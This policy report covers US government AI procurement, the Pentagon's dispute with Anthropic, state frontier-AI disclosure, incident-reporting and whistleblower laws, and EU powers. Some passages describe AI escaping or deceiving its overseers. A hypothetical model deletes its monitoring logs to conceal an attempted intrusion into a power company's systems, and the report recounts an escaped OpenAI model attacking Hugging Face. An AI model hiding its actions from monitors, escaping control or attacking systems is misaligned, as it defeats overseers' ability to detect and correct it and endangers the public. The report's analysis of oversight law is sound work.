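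### The federal rules for buying AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget writes most of the rules for civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI tells them to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A companion memorandum covers "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about medical care or benefits. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards and keep people in charge of them.

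President Trump added political terms in July 2025 with an order against "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can charge it for removing the model. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many other agencies, proposed a standard clause that would let the government use AI products for any lawful purpose. The clause would also forbid a model to refuse government requests because of its vendor's policies.

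These rules mostly address reliability, data protection and political bias. None of them requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it might evade human control.

### What federal money is worth to a developer

The largest public contracts are small compared with the developers' revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and made similar deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI. That is at most $100 million a year for each company. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, so the agreement could have provided about 0.7% of its revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, so its share was 0.5% or less. Both companies' revenue has grown since.

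Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1, presumably hoping for larger sales later. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles.

These figures leave out classified contracts and sales through other companies, such as the defence software company Palantir. Even if those omitted sales were five times as large as the Pentagon agreement, the total would have been only about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in February, which a frontier developer could afford to lose. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became far more dangerous to the company because the government also threatened its sales to other customers.

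### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

#### The contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later built a separate version for them called Claude Gov. The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding to. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

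In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract.

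The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. It argues that a company should not embed its product in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations", and elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight. But that is a reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer later told the court the government could choose not to buy Claude.

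#### The orders to stop

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act on February 24, he also threatened to label it a supply chain risk. The company refused his terms on February 26.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That order would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as a boot manufacturer's accounts.

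Many agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders to the company.

Hegseth formalized the label on March 3 under two statutes. Congress passed the first in 2010 to let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage sensitive systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the label under each statute in a different court, so it sued in San Francisco and Washington on March 9.

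More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could have paid it in a year. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

#### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the orders and the first label in March, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

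Lin relied heavily on the government's own conduct. Officials first said Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but the company showed it had no access to the model after delivery. They then argued Anthropic might sabotage a future version. The Pentagon conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after the formal label, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if he thought it was dangerous.

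A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in the case about the 2018 Act on September 25, by a vote of two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and allowed by contract, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

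Katsas's concern about future versions is reasonable, because nobody can fully inspect a model. But the same concern applies to every developer with views on how its models should behave. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude before using it, and could reject one that refused too many requests. Lin's explanation fits the timing better, because the Pentagon recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public.

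On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

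For now, the designation under the 2018 Act keeps Claude out of Pentagon work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reports that the government backed away from Hegseth's wider ban during the California case. A defence contractor can therefore use Claude in its work for customers other than the Pentagon.

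#### What happened to the safeguards

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they no longer restrain the Pentagon. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief said in October that the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies the Pentagon and had reasons to say so, but the claim fits the small size of the contract, and neither side depended much on the other.

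Purchasing power had already led Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiations before Hegseth made any threat. His threats then showed other developers what could happen if they refused to give up the rest. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the February orders. It said the agreement included protections, while Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo. He was criticising a competitor, so his description is weak evidence about the contract. But a developer negotiating with the Pentagon now has to weigh every limit it wants against the risk of a label that could drive away its other customers.

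### What states buy

States buy technology for schools, universities, hospitals, prisons and benefit offices. Trade estimates put state and local technology spending at well over $100 billion a year, about as much as the federal government spends. Only a small part of the state and local money goes to frontier developers. In 2025 California State University bought ChatGPT for about 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, at roughly $17 million over 18 months. That is about $11 million a year, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of around $13 billion. The students may be worth more to OpenAI than the money, because they could keep using ChatGPT at work.

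States may have much more leverage through Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but their reliance on federal money limits it. States run the programme, which costs more than $900 billion a year, and could require the insurers they hire to test any AI used to approve or refuse treatment. However, the federal government pays more than half of Medicaid's costs and up to 90% of the cost of building its computer systems, and it must approve large system purchases in advance. A state that wanted safety terms federal officials disliked might have to pay for the system alone.

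#### California's terms

California has had purchasing rules for generative AI since 2024, following a 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in their products. State departments must assess the risks before they buy, and their technology chiefs must review the assessment. The state's technology department gets involved in riskier purchases.

In March 2026 Newsom ordered officials to draft new certifications for AI vendors. Companies would explain how they prevent illegal content, such as sexual images of children, as well as harmful bias and violations of civil rights. In response to the Pentagon's label, the order also directs the state's information security chief to review federal supply chain designations and lets California keep buying from a company if the state finds its designation unjustified.

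This gives a developer some protection against federal pressure, though state sales could not replace billions of dollars in lost business. California's terms, like the federal ones, barely address catastrophic risk. The state could require any frontier model to pass an independent test for dangerous abilities before buying it.

#### Buying jointly

States can increase their leverage by using the same contract terms. Many already buy cloud services through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative in which one state runs the tender and others join the resulting contract. GovRAMP checks the security of cloud products once so that each state does not have to repeat the work. States could use the same arrangements for AI safety tests. One test would then serve 20 or 30 states, including small ones that could not hire their own testers.

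### When a buyer becomes a regulator

A state that buys or sells as a "market participant" is mostly exempt from the constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), for example, the Supreme Court let South Dakota sell cement from a state-owned plant to its own residents first during a shortage.

State purchasing is still subject to federal statutes. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The ban lasted three years, and Gould's also covered other firms' products that contained its parts. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing how to spend its own money. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because the state was punishing companies for past conduct, whatever the quality of their goods, and Congress had assigned the enforcement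 of labour law to a federal board.

In a later case, decided in 1993, the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors cleaning up Boston Harbor to accept an agreement with trade unions that ruled out strikes. The Court treated the agency as an ordinary buyer because the requirement covered a single project and a private owner might have wanted the same thing. Courts now ask whether a purchasing condition helps the state get the goods or services it needs, and whether it is narrow enough to show that the state isn't pursuing a wider policy.

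Massachusetts did worse when it used purchasing to influence a foreign country. In 1996 it put companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule, on a restricted list. State agencies could generally buy from a listed company only if its bid was at least 10% lower than the others. Three months later Congress passed milder sanctions on Burma, which the president could tighten or lift.

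In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices agreed that a Massachusetts purchasing law concerning Burma could not stand, even though Congress had said nothing about displacing state purchasing laws. The Massachusetts law penalised business that Congress had chosen to allow, and it stopped the president from offering Burma full relief from American sanctions in return for reforms. The European Union and Japan had also complained about the law to the World Trade Organization, and their complaints distracted from American diplomacy.

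For AI contracts, these cases suggest the following:

| Condition in a state contract | Likely view of the courts |
|---|---|
| The model must pass a safety test | Ordinary buying |
| The vendor must report the model's failures to the state | Ordinary buying |
| The vendor must follow its own safety framework for the model | Probably ordinary buying |
| The vendor must not sell untested models to anyone | Regulation |
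| The vendor must not do business in China | Regulation, with a high risk of conflict with federal foreign policy |

States may regulate as well as buy, so the fourth condition would not be unlawful just because it counts as regulation. But it would lose the protection states have when they act as buyers, and a future federal AI statute could displace it.

Lin made a similar distinction for the federal government, which has more freedom under the First Amendment when it chooses or manages its contractors than when it governs everyone else. She held that the February orders went beyond contracting because they also covered companies' private dealings with Anthropic. A state that blacklisted a developer for its political views would face the same objection.

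### Which purchases have a substitute

States can't replace the national government in defence and classified contracts. They don't buy intelligence systems or autonomous weapons, and they can't give a company the clearances it needs to supply them. If the Pentagon drops a safety term from these contracts, no state can restore it. Allied governments can write the term into their own military contracts, but not into American ones.

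State purchasing can partly substitute for federal civilian purchasing. A state can demand the same tests, reports and limits on data use as a federal agency, and it needs no federal approval unless federal money pays for the purchase. Even California spends too little on frontier models to change how a developer builds them. A large group of states using the same contract clause would have a better chance, particularly if the clause required a test that the developer could run once and show to every customer. The clause still would not cover a model that the developer never offers for sale.

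## What US states can supply: disclosure, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection

Unlike purchasing terms, a disclosure law can bind every large developer that operates in a state, including one that sells nothing to its government.

States have most of what they need to require disclosure. They have the legal authority, and California has jurisdiction over several leading developers. Developers already hold the information, so states don't need federal agencies to share secrets. States also need few experts of their own, because outsiders do much of the work of reading the disclosures. For example, a journalist in London or a regulator in Seoul can read a safety framework that a developer posts on its website to comply with California law.

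*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets developers choose their own safety practices but makes them publish evidence about the risks, which officials can check and lawmakers can use to write later laws.

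### The three state laws

New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027, though SB 315's main duties start a year later. Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

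| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Companies with full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
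| Report on each new model | By the release date, with a summary of risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
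| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who sues for fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit, January 1, 2028 |

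All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so a developer's framework need not address the Pentagon's lawful use of the model.

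A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. But the fines for breaking these rules apply only to the larger companies. A state would need some other law, such as one against unfair business practices, to punish a start-up for hiding an incident.

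The fines are small for a large developer. At the end of 2025, a $1 million fine would have equaled less than half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. An Attorney General could allege many violations at once, but the embarrassment of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

New York's office can write rules and consider new reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. California's agencies have much less freedom. The state's technology department will recommend new definitions each year, but only lawmakers can adopt them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that Congress could not keep a law like California's current, because it passes far fewer bills than California's legislature.

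### One incident under all three laws

Suppose a large developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and smaller offices in New York and Chicago. Staff in all three offices use an unreleased model to write software. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer finds that the model has been deleting entries from the logs the company uses to monitor it.

The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The three laws use the same definition, which has four categories:

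- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody has been hurt, so only the last category could apply. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but the model was doing ordinary work. Whether the catastrophic risk is materially higher depends on what the model was hiding. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the company has learned that the model was trying to break into a power company's control systems.

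In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Both reports are due by 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 6. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its report is due by March 18 if the state dates discovery to Wednesday, or by March 16 if it dates discovery to Monday. If the company found that people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

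The report can be very short. The company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and indicates on the state's form whether the incident involved internal use. It does not have to attach the logs or explain how it will prevent a repeat.

Officials in each state must review the report and may share it. California and Illinois can send it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. New York can send it to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover another state and perhaps a foreign safety institute. The public will not see the report, because all three states exempt it from their open-records laws. Each state will publish an anonymised annual summary instead, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

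An attorney general could sue if the company reported late, misled the public or broke its own safety framework. But none of the three laws lets officials order the company to switch the model off or repair its monitoring. A state would need a court injunction or a governor's emergency order to force either step.

### No power to block a release

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of running the law. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law lists a safety ground for rejecting it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year.

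In 2024, California lawmakers passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained a shutdown requirement.

Newsom has since moved closer to the idea. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The Legislature would have to pass a law to grant these powers.

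### What the Illinois audit checks

Starting in 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with parts blacked out. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

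The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, so they may know less about the developer's failings than the auditor does.

The audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework and does not test the model. If the framework requires only a weak test for biological dangers and the developer ran that test, the auditor can report full compliance. An audit can still catch a company that skipped its own procedures, which outsiders would struggle to discover. But a developer worried about its audit can write a less demanding framework.

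The auditor also depends on the developer for its fee and perhaps for next year's contract. Accountants have the same conflict of interest, and Congress created a public board to oversee them after Enron collapsed in 2001. Two new California laws take a step in that direction. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems.

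New York lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California lawmakers added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both states instead require developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

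### What disclosure has produced so far

#### Frameworks that developers already had

The number of published frameworks is poor evidence that SB 53 works, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, as the California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings. Anthropic, for instance, had a public safety policy from 2023 and added a separate framework to comply with SB 53 in December 2025.

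Early reviews rated the frameworks poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies did not state how much risk they would accept or what would make them pause development. SB 53 does little to raise these scores, because it lists topics a framework must address but does not define an adequate answer.

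The law should make more difference to developers that would otherwise publish late or not at all. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. If either company handled a model above the computing threshold this way today, it would risk a fine.

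SB 53 also makes it harder for developers to weaken a framework quietly, because they must publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure how often developers change their frameworks without disclosing it.

The clearest gain is the confidential summary of risks from internal use, which developers did not routinely give any state before. A release-day report would come too late, after months of internal use. But no outsider is required to verify the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate its risks, but argues that developers have little incentive to do so because regulators could later use a misleading written record against them. That argument is convincing only if someone eventually learns the truth, perhaps from an employee or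 after an accident.

SB 53 has probably led developers to disclose somewhat more than they would have volunteered, mostly to the state rather than to the public. Its own effect is hard to measure because the same companies face public pressure and European rules that also call for safety frameworks.

#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have them in place.

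According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The company had said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, said SB 53 asked companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no public case over the release appears to have followed.

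SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own promises, so a company that makes precise promises takes a larger legal risk than one that makes vague ones. New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" may help, since its Attorney General could argue that a vague framework fails to comply. California could get the same benefit by setting minimum standards, as Newsom now proposes.

#### The Hugging Face attack

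The first major incident after SB 53 took effect was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by an escaped OpenAI model. California officials concluded that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The statute helps explain that conclusion. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Property damage counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. The vetoed SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the attack, because it included incidents that increased the risk of a disaster, such as a model acting without a user's request. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

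The same definition leaves out most thefts. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. Three of the four incident categories require harm, although incident reports are most useful before anyone is hurt.

State officials responded to the Hugging Face attack anyway. On August 4 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, objecting that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was in fact "secure and isolated". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* put the coalition at 15 states. Few of them had a frontier AI law, and the Iowa and Pennsylvania attorneys general are Republicans, so interest in policing developers extends well beyond California.

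California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 he sued the company. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that poor security practices had made the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) also describes the case as being about missing safeguards. Failure to report under SB 53 is unlikely to be the main charge, since the state had already said that the attack fell below the threshold.

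Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 "amended to expand safeguards". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, linked the request to the Hugging Face attack. A company under investigation has reasons to appear cooperative, and a large developer can afford to comply with new rules more easily than a small one. But OpenAI's support makes it harder for other developers to argue that wider reporting is unworkable.

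California's annual summaries of incident reports are due to begin in January 2027. The first should show whether developers have reported anything the public did not already know. If they have reported almost no incidents, the narrow definition of an incident will be a more likely explanation than a year without serious ones.

### Whistleblower protection

Developers write most of these disclosures about themselves, so employees are often the only people who can tell officials that a document is false. For example, a safety tester at a California developer might learn that the company skipped a test its framework requires, then published a report implying that it had run the test.

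#### What SB 53 protects

The tester must first be a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester should qualify, but an engineer on another team might not, and a contractor probably would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

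The tester also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but the belief does not have to be correct. Here, the skipped test and the misleading report both look like violations.

SB 53 protects reports made to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not mention journalists or foreign regulators. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell its directors about reports every quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive that information.

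The company may not punish the tester or use a contract to prevent the report. A tester who is fired can sue, but must show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the tester anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

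According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025), the tester could obtain only such court orders and legal fees under SB 53. That would be a weak remedy for someone who has lost a career. But SB 53 leaves other state laws in place, and California's general whistleblower statute lets employees recover damages.

#### The broader general laws

California's general statute also reduces the harm from SB 53's narrow definition. It protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, including a breach of SB 53, to a government agency. An ordinary engineer would therefore be protected when reporting the skipped test, but would have much weaker protection when reporting a catastrophic danger that involved no legal violation.

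Illinois covers that case better. Its general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. SB 315 added protection for any employee who discloses a breach of the new AI law, with no limit on who may receive the information. However, few frontier AI researchers work in Illinois.

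CSIS and MultiState both point out that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The omission is less serious than it seems, because New York's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report a suspected violation or a serious public danger to a supervisor or a public body. California could close the largest gap in its own whistleblower protection by copying New York's general rule.

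#### Trade secrets

A tester who sends internal documents to the Attorney General may be disclosing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law, gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The only purpose of the disclosure must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

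This immunity covers reports of suspected violations of state law, so once SB 53 passed, California employees could safely report suspected breaches of it to state officials. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, leaks to the press or reports to foreign regulators. It also does not excuse an employee for breaking into a computer system to get the documents.

#### Classified information

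An employee cannot lawfully share classified information with a state Attorney General who lacks federal permission to receive it. If the NSA classified a result showing that a model had passed the agency's secret cyber threshold, an engineer could report it to an agency's inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. Reporting it to the California hotline could be a serious federal crime, and a state law against retaliation would be no defence.

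States can provide nearly all the protection that the federal government could give AI whistleblowers, but none where the evidence is classified. This gap will grow if the federal government classifies more of its work with developers. An employee can still report unclassified facts about the same model, such as a skipped test, but may need a lawyer with a security clearance to separate them from the classified facts.

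#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and several colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Companies could not make workers sign away these rights.

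A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the US Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. These terms are stronger than SB 53's, especially for contractors and for dangers that break no law. The bill focuses on reports to federal officials, Congress and managers, so state law would still matter to a worker who trusted the state Attorney General more than the federal government. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before the session ends.

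### When a state can't judge or stop a danger

In the hypothetical incident, three state offices would learn that a model had hidden an attack on a power company. But these laws don't give them access to the model, and they might have nobody who could tell whether the developer had fixed the problem.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, uses this weakness to argue for a limited state role. He supports state rules on disclosure, incident reports and audits, but thinks states should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and can use classified systems. OpenAI would benefit from having fewer reviewers. Lehane is right about classified information, but a state can hire technical experts if it is willing to pay them.

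Some of that hiring has begun. Bonta was building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). One of Ziosi's co-writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. New York and Illinois have steadier funding than California because they will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, a fee that California's SB 53 does not include.

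States could share one AI testing team instead of each hiring its own, much as the Multistate Tax Commission's staff audit large companies for several states at once. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in 1978 even though Congress had never approved the agreement behind it, partly because each state kept its own powers and could leave. A similar body for AI could employ 20 or 30 specialists, read incident reports from every member state and advise each Attorney General. States would first have to let it see confidential reports. New York's broad sharing rule may already allow this, while California and Illinois would probably need to amend theirs.

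After the first report, a shared team could also send the developer technical questions, arrange for an independent evaluator to test the repaired model, and explain to a judge why an injunction is urgent. It would still lack the classified knowledge needed to deal with nuclear and some cyber dangers.

In those cases, a state can refer the matter to the federal government, as all three laws permit. A report might go to CAISI for testing, to CISA if it concerned a power company, or to the FBI if it suggested a crime. Referral works well when federal agencies are willing to act but don't know about the danger. It helps much less when they have lost their staff or been ordered not to intervene, and a state cannot make them respond.

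States should therefore keep their own copies of incident reports. All three laws let officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if it is at least as strict. New York would still require developers to send the state every report. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. California could accept a federal rule even if the state received no reports under it. Its Office of Emergency Services would have to withdraw that approval if the federal rule no longer met the standard, but by then the office might have missed months of incidents.

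## What foreign regulators can supply

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has had the power to get access to a model and to order its developer to withdraw it. It can use both powers against American developers that sell in Europe. None of the three state laws gives officials either power. Britain doesn't have them either, but its government testers see some American models before the public does.

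### Market access

The EU's power over American developers comes from its market of about 450 million people, but it cannot send inspectors into their US offices. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Some developers will follow a European rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect". Following the rule everywhere is often cheapest when it concerns the model itself, because a frontier model costs too much to train twice. If a developer tests a model for help with biological weapons because the EU requires it, Americans who use the same model benefit too.

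Complying only in Europe makes more sense when a rule concerns the service around the model, since a website can show different labels in Paris and Chicago. A developer can also withhold a single product from the EU. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for about two months in 2023 after offering it in 180 other countries. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models excluded people and companies based in the EU.

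As a last resort, a developer can leave a foreign regulator's market. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. The possibility still limits what a foreign regulator can demand, because a rule that costs a developer more than it earns in Europe gives it a reason to pull out. A small country acting alone would reach that limit much sooner than the EU. A developer's departure would also do little for Europeans' safety, since a pathogen designed in Ohio with the model's help could still infect people in Lyon.

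### The EU's duties for the most capable models

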